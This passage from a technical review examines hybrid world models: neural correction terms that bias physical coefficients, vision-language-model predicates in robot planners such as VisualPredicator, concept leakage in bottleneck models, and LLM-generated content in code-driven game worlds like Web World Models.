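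Yin and colleagues prove that a smallest correction exists if, for every possible true law, the family of equations contains at least one nearest member (a proximinal set). The smallest correction is unique if there is always exactly one nearest member (a Chebyshev set). If a could only be 1 or 2 and the true law were −1.5x, for instance, both values would be equally near, so the smallest correction would not be unique. With the usual measure of size, the root mean square, there is always exactly one nearest member if the family is closed and convex. A family is convex if any weighted average of two members also belongs to it. The equations −ax with a ≥ 0 meet both conditions.

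The coasting robot shows what a unique answer is worth. The squared size of the correction, as a function of a, is

S(a) = ∫₀¹ (−x − 0.2x³ + ax)² dx = (a − 1)²/3 − 0.08(a − 1) + 0.04/7

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(a − 1)/3 = 0.08, so a = 1.12. This minimum is unique, but the true friction coefficient is 1.00. Over speeds from 0 to 1, the curve 0.2x³ partly resembles a straight line, and minimizing the correction moves that part into the friction term.

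The fitted friction coefficient a also depends on which speeds the robot reached. If they are spread evenly from 0 to L, the same calculation gives a = 1 + 0.12L². The coefficient would be 1.48 with data up to a speed of 2, and 1.03 with data up to 0.5. Two laboratories with the same robot could therefore publish different friction coefficients, each the unique solution for its own data.

In practice, the bias can be small. Yin and colleagues simulated three physical systems, left one mechanism out of the equations and compared the fitted coefficients with the true ones. The last two columns give the squared size of the network's output, first with the mechanism missing and then with the full equations.

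| System and missing mechanism | Coefficient error, equations alone | Coefficient error with APHYNITY | Correction, mechanism missing | Correction, full equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spreading chemicals, their reactions | 67.6% | 2.3% | 67 | 0.0000015 |
| Waves, damping | 10.4% | 0.3% | 71 | 4.5 |
| Pendulum, friction | 13.2% | 4.0% | 132 | 8.5 |

The coefficients were much more accurate with a network than without one. When an incomplete equation is fitted alone, its coefficients become distorted to make up for what is missing. A network removes the need for this. For the chemicals, fitting both parts together without minimizing the correction gave an error of 6.4%, so an unrestricted network doesn't always make the coefficients very inaccurate. The remaining bias is probably small here because the missing mechanisms are not very similar to the known ones. A pendulum's friction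 depends on its speed and the pull of gravity depends on its angle, whereas both of the robot's drag terms depend on speed.

HDTwinGen's comparison also includes APHYNITY, whose error on the tumour with both treatments was about 1,210, compared with 6.39 for the textbook equations alone. APHYNITY started from similar equations and is supposed to rely on them as much as possible, so this looks more like a training failure than a fair test of the idea.

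### Other safeguards

Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, found a case where penalizing the size of the correction works poorly. The system is a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force has a linear and a cubic part, and the code contains only the linear part. The error in the spring's coefficient was 0.187 with the penalty and 0.013 with Takeishi's own method, though the two models predicted about equally well (errors of 0.068 and 0.064). Takeishi does not explain the failure, but the likely reason is the effect that turned 1.00 into 1.12, since here too a cubic term is missing beside a linear one.

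Takeishi's method is based on the idea that a wrong coefficient needs a finely tuned network to cancel it. During training, the optimizer shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that worsens the predictions most, then improves the model from there. This favours solutions that still work when the weights are a little off, which should be the ones that leave the network a simple task. The method also suits models in which the network transforms the equations' output instead of adding to it, where the size of the correction has no obvious definition. In a real wind tunnel, it reduced the coefficient's error relative to a reference value from 0.70 to 0.02, and the prediction error hardly changed.

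Stronger penalties can also make predictions worse. For a pendulum, penalizing the correction gave the most accurate coefficient of all the methods but made the prediction error almost five times as large as with no penalty. Takeishi warns that no general method is certain to find the correct value, partly because a correct value often doesn't exist when the equations are incomplete.

A simpler approach is to fit the equations first, freeze their coefficients and train a network on the remaining error. *Integrating Mechanistic and Data-Driven Models for Neurological Disorders through Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes this two-stage training, and *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics* (2026) applies it to the adoption of electric freight vehicles. In the freight model, the network's output layer starts at zero, so the model begins as pure equations.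 Freezing the coefficients ensures that the network does not alter them, but they may already be wrong. For the coasting robot, fitting −ax to the measured rates minimizes the same expression as before and again gives 1.12. Fitting incomplete equations to whole trajectories can be worse, with errors of 10% to 68% in the table above.

*DynaSeek* (2026) uses a language model to propose equations for the inverters that connect power sources to the grid. Before fitting each candidate, it checks, among other things, that the units match and the equations can be solved. HDTwinGen's fifth tumour program would fail a unit check, because one line adds a drug dose in milligrams per cubic metre to a radiation dose in gray. These checks do not test whether a fitted value is right.

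### G-Sim: calibration without a correction term

A follow-up, *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025), uses no neural network in its predictions. A language model writes the simulator as a set of modules, for example for patient arrivals, bed allocation and discharge. The program may contain chance events and whole-number counts, which HDTwinGen's smooth rates of change do not suit. These features also rule out fitting by gradients, so G-Sim treats the program as a black box and runs it with many different coefficients. It can search for the best single set with an evolutionary method, or use simulation-based inference, which trains a neural network, but only to estimate a probability distribution over the coefficients. The language model then receives a summary of the remaining mismatches and revises the modules.

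The tests used three handmade simulators. The metric was the Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole distribution of simulated next states with the true one (lower is better).

| Model | COVID-19 | Supply chain | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
| Language model's first program, not calibrated | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
| G-Sim, evolutionary search | 0.41 | 1.55 | 101 |
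| G-Sim, simulation-based inference | 0.35 | 1.22 | 5.2 |

For the hospital, almost all of the improvement came with simulation-based inference rather than the evolutionary search. For the supply chain, the margins of error are larger than the differences between the models.

G-Sim's epidemic model has no neural network alongside the infection rate that could cancel its effect, so Holt and colleagues could simulate lockdowns by multiplying the rate by 0.05 to 0.3. The predictions followed the true course of the epidemic, although the training data contained no lockdown. They also used G-Sim to choose how many hospital beds to add and when to start a lockdown. The resulting policy had the right number of extra beds, 2,500, but started the lockdown on day 15 instead of day 10. Holt and colleagues call the two policies nearly identical, and their listed costs differ by 12%. But beds and lockdown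 cost the same in both, so the whole difference comes from the number of patients without a bed, 7,303 compared with 3,874.

Removing the network doesn't guarantee true coefficients either. Holt and colleagues stress that the uncertainty is estimated on the assumption that the program has the right structure. If a program for the coasting robot contained only −ax, fitting it to enough data could give a narrow range around 1.12 that excludes the true value.

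### Checking a correction term

The last two lines of the tumour program above show how little the code of a hybrid twin guarantees about its behaviour. The network receives the whole state and both doses, and it can add any number to either rate. Radiotherapy doesn't appear in the equation for the drug, but the network may still make it change the drug's concentration. If the code limited the correction, for instance to 10% of the equation's value, a reader would know the most it could change each rate. Without a limit, the reader has to run the model to find out how large the correction gets.

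The simplest test is to compute the ratio of the correction's size to the size of the equation's output over the recorded states, separately for each variable. An average over all variables could hide the problem in the drug example, because tumour volumes are much larger than drug concentrations. A large ratio means that the equation does not explain the prediction. A small ratio does not show that the equation is correct, because for the coasting robot the wrong coefficient of 1.12 gives a smaller ratio (5%) than the true coefficient (13%).

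A reader can also set the correction to zero, keep the coefficients as they are and run the model again. This differs from the "equations only" column for HDTwinGen, which covers programs that GPT-4 wrote without a network. In the fifth tumour program, switching off the network would make the drug accumulate in patients with small tumours, which is clearly wrong. Takeishi ran a similar test with a device that shines coloured light through filters. In the model trained without a safeguard, the equations alone sometimes produced the wrong colour, even though the full model fitted the images well.

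Neither test shows whether the data determine the coefficient. Checking this requires fixing the coefficient at several values, retraining the network each time and comparing the prediction errors. If the errors are all about the same, as they would be for the coasting robot, the coefficient's value comes from the training method, not the data. On a real machine there is often no true value to compare with. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026) reports that neural corrections improved predictions for a real vehicle, but its evidence that the physical coefficients were accurate comes from simulation.

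It also helps to plot the correction against each variable. With a = 1.12, the robot's correction is slightly positive up to a speed of about 0.77 and then falls more and more steeply. The network has no data beyond the recorded speeds. If the correction continued in a straight line from a speed of 1, the model would predict a rate of −2.80 at a speed of 2, where the true rate is −3.60. A correction that is growing at the edge of the data is therefore a warning against using the model beyond that range.

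The correction can depend only on the network's inputs. Holt and colleagues altered the tumour simulator in five ways, two of which made growth rise and fall with the date. HDTwinGen's error was about 54 in those two cases and below 0.3 in the others, presumably because the program did not receive the date. Plotting the remaining errors over time would have revealed the pattern.

The shape of a correction can also suggest which mechanism is missing. The downward bend in the robot's plot points to drag that grows faster than speed. If someone adds a term −bx³ to the code and fits the model again, the smallest possible correction is zero, reached only at a = 1 and b = 0.2. Similarly, in APHYNITY's tests with the two chemicals, the correction fell almost to zero once the equations included the reactions, and the error in the coefficients fell from 2.3% to 0.1%.

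## Predicates answered by a vision-language model: VisualPredicator

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot planner whose world model consists of predicates and rules. A predicate is a named property that is true or false of particular objects, such as `JugInMachine(jug, machine)`, and the rules specify how each action changes these facts. Each predicate is a short Python function. Some of these functions put a question about the camera image to a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and replies in text. Here the network can only answer yes or no, whereas the network in a hybrid digital twin can add any number to a prediction. A person can follow the reasoning from the answers to the plan, but it is harder to tell whether the answers are right and whether the network detects the property that the predicate names.

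### From an image to a plan

In one of the test domains, Coffee, a simulated robot arm has to make coffee and pour it into cups. Two of its predicates look roughly like this:

```python
def holding(state, robot, jug):
    if state.get(robot, "fingers") > 0.5:      # the gripper is open
        return False
    picture = state.crop_to_objects([robot, jug])
    return ask_vlm(f"{robot.name} is holding {jug.name}", picture)

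def jug_in_machine(state, robot, jug, machine):
    if holding(state, robot, jug):
        return False
    picture = state.crop_to_objects([jug, machine])
    return ask_vlm(f"{jug.name} is placed inside {machine.name}", picture)
```

The first function returns False without querying the network if the gripper is open, because an open gripper can't be holding anything. Otherwise it crops the image to the relevant objects and gives the network a sentence to evaluate. The second function calls the first, so a wrong answer about holding can also produce a wrong answer about the machine. VisualPredicator labels each object in the image with a number to make the network's task easier. The prompt also includes the previous image, the action just taken and the previous answer.

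Running all the predicates on the first image gives a list of true facts. The planner then works with learned rules such as these:

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twist the jug | GripperOpen | JugUpright | – |
| Pick up the jug | GripperOpen, JugUpright | RobotHoldingJug | GripperOpen |
| Place it in the machine | RobotHoldingJug | GripperOpen, JugInMachine | RobotHoldingJug |
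| Turn on the machine | JugInMachine | JugFilled | – |
| Pick up the jug again | JugInMachine | RobotHoldingJug | GripperOpen, JugInMachine |
| Pour | JugFilled, RobotHoldingJug | CupFilled, JugTilted | – |

For each action, the planner checks the second column against the current facts, adds the facts in the third column and removes those in the fourth. This is the transition function, and it uses no images. If the jug starts turned the wrong way, the plan for one cup is all the actions in the table, in order from top to bottom.

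If the network wrongly answers that the jug is already in the machine, the plan omits the first three actions and the robot turns on an empty machine. VisualPredicator then executes other plans until one works, up to a limit of 100 plans in Coffee and eight in the other domains.

### Inventing the predicates

The robot starts with built-in skills such as picking and pouring, the tracked positions of all objects, and rules that are almost empty. PoE-World needed a similar list of objects, which people had to correct by hand. The robot tries plans and records which actions succeed and which fail. A vision-language model then proposes new predicates. Some prompts contain states in which a skill worked and states in which it failed, and others contain images from before and after a success.

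A third kind of prompt requests logical extensions of existing predicates. This produced `BlocksDistributedEvenly`, which counts the blocks on two plates and compares the totals in ordinary Python, without calling the network. The robot needed this predicate in the Balance domain, where a machine starts only if both plates hold the same number of blocks. The robot has to discover that condition.

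A search then keeps the few predicates whose rules best separate successful actions from failed ones. In one Coffee run, it chose 9 of 46 candidates over eight rounds, and the number of failed training plans fell from 800 to zero.

VisualPredicator also keeps preconditions short. In training tasks with a single cup, the jug may always be in the machine just before the robot pours. An older learning method, which keeps every fact that was true each time, would make this a precondition, so the robot would put the jug back in the machine before filling each additional cup. With the older method, success fell from 96% to 12% in a block-stacking domain but stayed at 65.3% in Coffee.

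The printed rules for Coffee seem to contain traces of wrong answers. In a second rule for turning on the machine, the jug stops being in the machine when the machine starts. The pouring rule also has four versions with identical preconditions, and in three of them the robot no longer holds the jug afterwards. This is probably an example of the risk described in the first section, that a repair loop would turn a detector's mistakes into rules. Because the preconditions are the same, the planner can choose whichever version gives the shortest plan. For two cups, that is the one in the table above, which happens to be the most realistic.

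### Success rates and failures of perception

Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated domains, with five training runs per domain and 50 test tasks per run. The test tasks had more objects than the training tasks. The next table shows the percentage of test tasks solved. The "Object features only" version can use positions and similar measurements, but it cannot query the network about images or build predicates from other predicates.

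| Domain | Before learning | Object features only | VisualPredicator | Handwritten model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover (put blocks on marked areas) | 68.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blocks (build towers) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| Cover Heavy (some blocks too heavy to lift) | 36.7 | 46.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Coffee | 0.0 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 99.3 |
| Balance | 25.3 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

VisualPredicator failed a third of the tasks in Coffee, although the paper describes its results as near-perfect in all domains. The version limited to features such as object positions did slightly better there, even though the paper says these are not enough to tell reliably whether the jug is in the machine. Predicates built on other predicates help in Blocks and Balance, so the results in those domains don't isolate the value of visual questions. The clearest evidence of that value comes from Cover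 Heavy, where a block's appearance shows whether the robot can lift it.

Two other baselines did worse. A vision-language model that planned directly from the image handled simple tasks, but often tried to pick up a block while the robot was already holding one. A reinforcement learning method made little progress with a similar amount of experience.

Liang and colleagues call the accuracy of the vision-language model's answers a primary limitation. In Cover Heavy, the light and heavy blocks were at first different materials, such as wood and metal. The vision-language model proposed the right predicates, `IsWood` and `IsMetal`, but could not answer them consistently. Its answers about white and black blocks were also unreliable, so the team switched to green and red. In Coffee, it could not tell whether the jug was full, so the team supplied that fact directly. The success rates therefore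 apply to scenes that the team had adjusted to suit the vision-language model. Liang and colleagues expect it to find real photographs easier than crude simulator graphics.

A successor, *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), avoids this difficulty by adding rules for things that happen without the robot, such as water heating up after someone switches on a burner. Each rule has conditions, an effect and a probability distribution over the delay, so the robot can plan to do something else while it waits. ExoPredicator solved nearly all tasks in three simulated domains and over 80% in two others. In these experiments, though, the predicates read object features supplied by the simulator rather than images, so the results don't measure errors in perception. ExoPredicator also assumes that each effect has only one outside cause. It learned that water spills when no jug is under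 the tap, but not that water also spills when the jug is full.

### Ten answers at 95%

If each answer is right 95% of the time and a plan depends on ten independent answers, all ten are right with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Raising this to 95% would require each answer to be right about 99.5% of the time. The number of questions can also grow quickly. With six blocks, checking whether each block is on each of the others takes 30 questions, and at 95% accuracy per question, all 30 answers are right only 21% of the time. Program logic reduces the number of questions, as the gripper check does, but it also carries errors forward, so one wrong answer about which block is on which can lead the code to conclude that a covered block is free to move.

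Evidence from real robots suggests that wrong answers are the main problem. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had people demonstrate how to clean up a room (six demonstrations) and operate a juicer (ten). Their system, pix2pred, learned predicates and rules from these demonstrations and used them to plan for a Spot robot. It produced a correct plan in all 15 cleaning tests and 10 of 15 juicer tests, or 25 of 30 overall, compared with 16 of 30 for a vision-language model that planned directly. In every pix2pred failure on these real tasks, the learned rules were adequate, but its vision-language model had misjudged at least one predicate in the test scene.

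Pix2pred tolerates some noise while it learns. A fact can become a precondition if it held in at least 80% of the relevant examples, so a few wrong answers do not rule it out. The system also deletes any rule that accounts for less than 5% of an action's recorded uses, which could remove some of the odd coffee rules. Neither measure helps when the network gives wrong answers about the scene in which the robot has to act.

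In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much one unreliable predicate can reduce planning success. They tested pix2pred on photographs of cluttered tables. It failed to invent some essential predicates, so they gave it a correct set and used the vision-language model only to judge whether each predicate was true. Pix2pred then planned correctly in 33.3% of held-out table-cleaning tasks. When they also supplied the correct answers for whether the robot was near the box, this rose to 73.3%. In a second domain, the same change raised success from 18.0% to 87.3%. Pix2pred is a competitor to their own method, but the two versions they compared differed only in these answers.

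### Asking again and tracking a belief

The simplest remedy is to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. If mistakes are independent, this raises the accuracy of one answer from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance that all ten answers are right from 60% to 93%. But a network that can't distinguish wood from metal will make the same mistake every time. If half of the 5% error comes from questions the network always gets wrong, majority voting raises the chance of ten right answers only to 76%. Asking about images from new camera angles should help more than repeating questions about the same image.

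A planner can also keep track of its uncertainty. RoVLaP, which Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) introduce in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, reads the probabilities that the vision-language model gives to "true" and "false" and rescales them to add up to one. If p is the resulting probability of "true", the belief changes as follows:

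new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

Starting from even odds, three readings of 0.8 give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985. The network can also output "null" if the image doesn't show enough, which leaves the belief unchanged.

RoVLaP then looks for one plan that works in every likely state. Suppose ten facts each have a probability of 0.95. The most likely combination has a probability of 0.60, and each combination that differs from it in one fact has a probability of 0.032. Together, these 11 combinations cover 91% of the probability, so the planner can ignore the other 1,013. A plan that works in all 11 succeeds at least 91% of the time, provided the probabilities are right and the actions work as expected. Azran and colleagues report that RoVLaP succeeded more often in simulated household tasks than planning that treated the answers as certain.

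The update formula treats every reading as new evidence, so maintaining a belief can make a systematic error worse. If the network processes the same misleading scene ten times and each time assigns a probability of 0.8 to something false, the odds in favour of the falsehood exceed a million to one.

Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing*, let a predicate be known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. A robot that has to throw away empty cups starts with "unknown" for each cup and plans to look into it from above. Pix2pred would treat "unknown" as false and might never look. However, Zhao and colleagues assume in their planning model that every observation is correct, so "unknown" doesn't cover what the robot has misread. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), another planner that relies on a vision-language model, uses true-or-false answers and leaves tracking a belief to future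 work.

A belief can also be entirely neural. In *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models*, Bagaria, Sebastian and Patel (2026) raised a robot's success rate from 32.5% to 77.5% by adding a neural belief. This belief is a compact set of numbers without named facts, so a person can't look up what it represents about the world.

### Names and what the network detects

In Cover Heavy, VisualPredicator invented a predicate called `IsBlack` and learned that the robot can pick up a block only if it is black. (The paper prints this version but says the final blocks were green and red.) The name accurately describes the question put to the network, but the rule uses colour as a substitute for weight, because the heavy blocks in this simulator are white. Anyone who reads the rule can see the mistake and predict that the planner will not plan to pick up a white block, even if it is made of foam.

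The name `holding` can mislead in a way that is harder to notice, because the predicate's prompt includes the action just taken. If that action was "pick up the jug", the network could answer yes largely because of the text, even if the image is unclear. Pix2pred's prompt also has the network list the expected changes before judging the image. This context makes the answers more accurate on average, but may make them least reliable when something unexpected has happened.

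Wang and colleagues' own system, UniPred, trains a small neural classifier for each predicate instead of querying a vision-language model. A language model proposes which actions should switch the predicate on or off, and training penalizes the classifier when its answers don't change accordingly. No one has to label images. UniPred planned correctly in 92% of the held-out table-cleaning tasks, well above pix2pred, even when pix2pred's answers were partly corrected. But one of UniPred's predicates is named `P_toy_table_0`, and a reader can tell from the name only that it relates a toy to a table.

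Suppose a classifier's answer has to change from yes to no when the robot picks a toy up from the table, and stay the same during all other actions. A classifier that detects whether the toy is on the table meets this requirement, but so does one that detects table-coloured pixels around the toy. The two would give different answers if the table were replaced with one of another colour. The rules would be the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them which one the network has learned.

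### Concept leakage

Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts named concepts from an image, for example whether a bird has a red beak, and then predicts the final label from the concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ the list of predicted concepts and ŷ the predicted label. The concepts are supposed to explain the label, but the first network usually outputs graded scores, and the second can learn to use information in those scores beyond the named concepts. This problem is usually called leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues traced several failures of such models to it.

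A neural network could score `JugInMachine` at 0.91 when the jug in the machine is full and 0.97 when it is empty. Both scores mean yes, but a second network trained together with the first could use the difference to tell whether the jug is full, and a person reading the scores would not know. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example from photographs of people, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because this helps it predict "male". The paper adds that even accurate concepts can leak information in this way, and that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance.

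Graded scores can carry a lot of information that yes-or-no values lose. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports an average accuracy on one artificial dataset of 0.995 with graded scores and 0.486 with yes-or-no values.

There are several ways to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the excess accuracy over the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts:

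Λ = max(accuracy with predicted concepts − best accuracy with true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and a model reaches 90%, the extra 10 points must come from something else. Other measures compare amounts of information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested one such measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control how much information leaked.

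*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two such measures to four designs. One measure is how much more information a predicted concept contains about the label than the true concept does. It was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and about twice as high for two designs with richer concept representations (0.098 and 0.108). A fourth design scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the prediction. Each result comes from a single training run.

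Some researchers defend leakage because forcing a model to rely on its concepts alone can make it much less accurate (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). This is likely when the list of concepts is incomplete, as a robot's short list of predicates may well be.

### Yes-or-no answers, audits and replacements

VisualPredicator's rules never see a graded score. A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability q carries

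H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when q is 0.5, and only 0.29 bits when the answer is "yes" 95% of the time. A score with two decimal places could carry more than six bits, and a network that fills in typed text fields could carry far more. In the coffee example, 0.91 and 0.97 both become "yes", and the information about whether the jug is full disappears.

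*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding to yes or no as an ad hoc way of limiting information. Rounding limits each predicate separately, so ten predicates can still distinguish 1,024 situations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about images of handwritten digits.

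A predicate's single bit can also encode the wrong fact. For example, a `JugInMachine` predicate that responds to the machine's indicator light is wrong whenever the light is on and the machine is empty. VisualPredicator is partly protected from this because its vision-language model isn't trained to make the plans succeed. But its search favours predicates whose answers predict which actions will work, so it can choose an inaccurate predicate over an accurate one if the inaccurate one predicts this better. UniPred's classifiers are more at risk because training adjusts them directly to fit the rules.

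Rounding the probabilities also discards the uncertainty that a belief should represent. RoVLaP keeps the graded probabilities but puts them into a fixed formula. They can be inaccurate, but they don't become a channel for hidden information, because no later network learns to interpret small differences between them.

Labelled images can show what a predicate really detects. If the network makes no mistakes on 59 randomly chosen images, its error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.5%, which a plan that relies on ten answers would need, takes 598 images without a mistake. Random images may not be enough, because properties that usually occur together will also occur together in the sample. An audit of `holding` should therefore include failed attempts to pick up the jug, and an audit of `P_toy_table_0` should include tables of different colours.

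Because each predicate is a separate function, an engineer can replace a bad one without changing the rest of the program. For example, a weight sensor could replace `IsBlack`, as long as it also returns True or False. The experiment with the robot and the box shows that replacing a predicate can also reveal the source of failures. However, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that in a model with leakage, correcting a concept by hand may lower accuracy, because the correction removes extra information that the rest of the model relies on. Rules learned from a predicate's faulty answers could cause a similar problem, so it is safer to learn the rules again from the same recordings after replacing the predicate.

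## Code for the state, generative models for words and images

VisualPredicator uses a neural network to interpret images and code to work out what follows. A program can also come first, keeping the state and applying the rules before a neural generative model turns the result into text or pictures. In POMDP terms, the program then supplies the transitions and the generative model supplies the observations.

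Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, built websites in which code holds the state and a language model writes the text. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Code World Model*, use a video model to draw the scene and a language model to revise the rules. Their term "Code World Model" refers to the whole system, including the video model. Both papers support their claims with demonstrations, but neither measures how often the words or images contradict the state in the code.

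### Code first, description second

Feng and colleagues split the state into two layers, which they call physics and imagination. The physics layer, P, holds things like inventories, coordinates and locks. The imagination layer, W, holds descriptions, dialogue and visual style. After an action a, code computes the new physics, and a language model π then writes text to match:

P′ = f(P, a), then W′ ~ π(W′ | P′)

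CASSANDRA also runs its code first, but the networks' output goes back into the code the next day. In the design this section describes, the function f never receives W, so a badly written description can't open a lock or add money. A reader can work out the physics from the code alone.

The formula also leaves out the previous text, so a language model that has described an innkeeper as bald may later give him hair. To avoid this, one of the demonstrations, an endless novel called Bookshelf, departs from the formula by passing the language model a short summary of the story and the most recent text. Feng and colleagues found it useful to keep this stored state small and typed.

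"Typed" means that the code declares which fields a reply must have. The paper's example is a planet:

```typescript
interface Planet { biome: string; hazard: string; }
```

The language model has to return these fields as JSON, a standard text format for data, so the program can always read the reply. Feng and colleagues say this eliminates structural hallucinations, but a type check tests only the form. A `string` can contain any text, so "The door stands open" is a valid description even if the corridor code has the caretaker's door locked. A list of permitted values would prevent some contradictions, though not in a field meant for free prose.

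The demonstrations are weak evidence that the text fits the world. One is a travel atlas that generates a guide to any point on the globe. Code works out which visual themes suit a place, and the language model picks one. Feng and colleagues count "desert-bloom" as a correct theme for a spot near Nairobi, though the city has a mild highland climate and two rainy seasons.

If the language model is too slow, the system reuses stored text, and if the model is unavailable, code fills in a template. In Galaxy Travel Atlas, a map of invented star systems, the layout and each planet's type and risk level stay the same without the language model, and only the descriptions and mission briefs become generic.

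### Does a seed make a place permanent?

Nobody can store an endless galaxy, so Galaxy Travel Atlas computes each place when a player arrives. A hash function converts the coordinates into a number that looks random but is always the same for those coordinates. This number is the seed, the starting point for all the random choices about the place. In simplified form:

```python
def visit(x, y):
    seed = hash_coordinates(x, y)
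    planet = generate_planet(seed)              # ordinary code
    if seed not in saved_text:
        saved_text[seed] = ask_llm(planet, seed)
    return planet, saved_text[seed]
```

Feng and colleagues claim that a seed gives every place a permanent description "with no storage cost". This is true of `generate_planet`, because ordinary code makes the same choices from the same seed. It is doubtful for the language model, because a seed fixes the random draws but not the model's probabilities, which can change slightly from one request to the next.

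The best evidence comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines. The company set the temperature of a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to zero and sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. At that setting the model always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so there were no random draws for a seed to fix. The model still gave 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match at most about 8% of the time.

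The replies differ because a server processes many users' requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, and because of rounding, the order affects the sum. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Such differences are usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 replies. Then 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

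The researchers then rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new arithmetic raised the time for 1,000 replies from 26 to 42 seconds. Someone who runs the model can therefore make its text repeatable. But Galaxy Travel Atlas gets its text from an outside provider, and its operator can't change the provider's arithmetic. Similarly, Six and colleagues found that identical requests with the same seed produced different programs when they used Pinductor.

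A planet description of a few dozen words might still come out the same on most visits, given how long the Feynman replies matched, but it is `saved_text` that makes the text reliably permanent. Feng and colleagues describe a similar cache in Galaxy Travel Atlas, which stores the text for each seed in files. They present it as a way to reduce calls to the language model, but it also contradicts the claim about storage. The files grow with the number of places that players visit, and if someone deletes them, the descriptions may change.

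Saved text can also become outdated. The seed depends only on the coordinates, so a description of a locked door would remain after the player unlocked it. One of Feng and colleagues' formulas makes the text depend on the current physics, and another makes it identical on every visit to a location, which can both be true only if nothing there changes. That is fine for planets that players only look at, but a game with doors would have to store the text under both the seed and the state of the lock.

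### Cards that become rules

In AI Spire, another of the demonstrations, the language model's output does enter the physics. The player fights enemies with a deck of cards and wins new cards, which Gemini Flash, a fast Google model, invents on the spot. The player can also make a wish. The paper's example is a fireball that burns the enemy badly and also freezes it. A reply might look like this, in simplified form:

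```json
{"name": "Frostfire", "type": "ATTACK", "cost": 2,
 "description": "Burn the enemy for 12 and freeze it.",
 "effects": ["burn 12", "freeze 1"]}
```

The game's code ignores the name and description when someone plays the card. It reads only the effect codes, which come from a fixed vocabulary:

```python
def play(card, enemy):
    for effect in card["effects"]:
        code, amount = effect.split()
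        if code == "burn":
            enemy["burn"] += int(amount)
        elif code == "freeze":
            enemy["frozen"] += int(amount)
```

The language model can combine these effects in new ways but can't add a new kind of effect. A reader can tell from the list of codes everything a card could do, including cards that don't exist yet. AI Spire calls a language model only to create a card, whereas one of WALL-E's rules calls one every time it runs. Once created, the card is ordinary data, and anyone who reads it can work out exactly what it will do in the next fight.

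The size of an effect is less predictable. The checks Feng and colleagues describe cover a card's cost and type, but the language model sets the amount of burn. Without a further limit in the code, "burn 12000" would be as valid as "burn 12". Cards that are harmless alone can also break the game together. One generated card, Echoing Blade, deals 7 damage and retrieves an attack card from the discard pile. If it cost nothing to play, two copies could keep retrieving each other and defeat any enemy.

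A card's description may not match its effect codes either. The player chooses a card by reading a description such as "Burn the enemy for 12", but no check compares the description with the effects. Code could write the description from the effect codes instead, which would remove the risk but make the cards duller to read.

AI Alchemy lets the language model add to the rules during play. It simulates grains of material that fall, flow and react on a grid. When two materials touch for the first time, the language model determines what they produce, and the program saves the answer as a rule for all later collisions. The code still controls how powders, liquids and gases move and limits quantities such as the rate of decay. But the reaction table starts out incomplete, so a reader can predict how a new material will fall but may not know how it will react with fire.

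The saved rules can also interact. In one demonstration, life and fire made ash, ash and water made nutrient mud, and mud and life made more life. Each rule is plausible, but together they can let one material take over the grid. Feng and colleagues added an optional AI supervisor that monitors the totals and sends rain or fire when one material dominates. A language model call thus corrects the effects of earlier calls, and a reader can't predict from the rules in the code when it will do so.

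### A coding agent behind a video model

Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a fantasy game in which a player assassinates a city's ruler and leaves. While the player is away, factions should fight over the succession and trade should suffer. A video model alone would have trouble simulating this, because video shows only the outcomes of such processes and current video models typically train on clips shorter than a minute.

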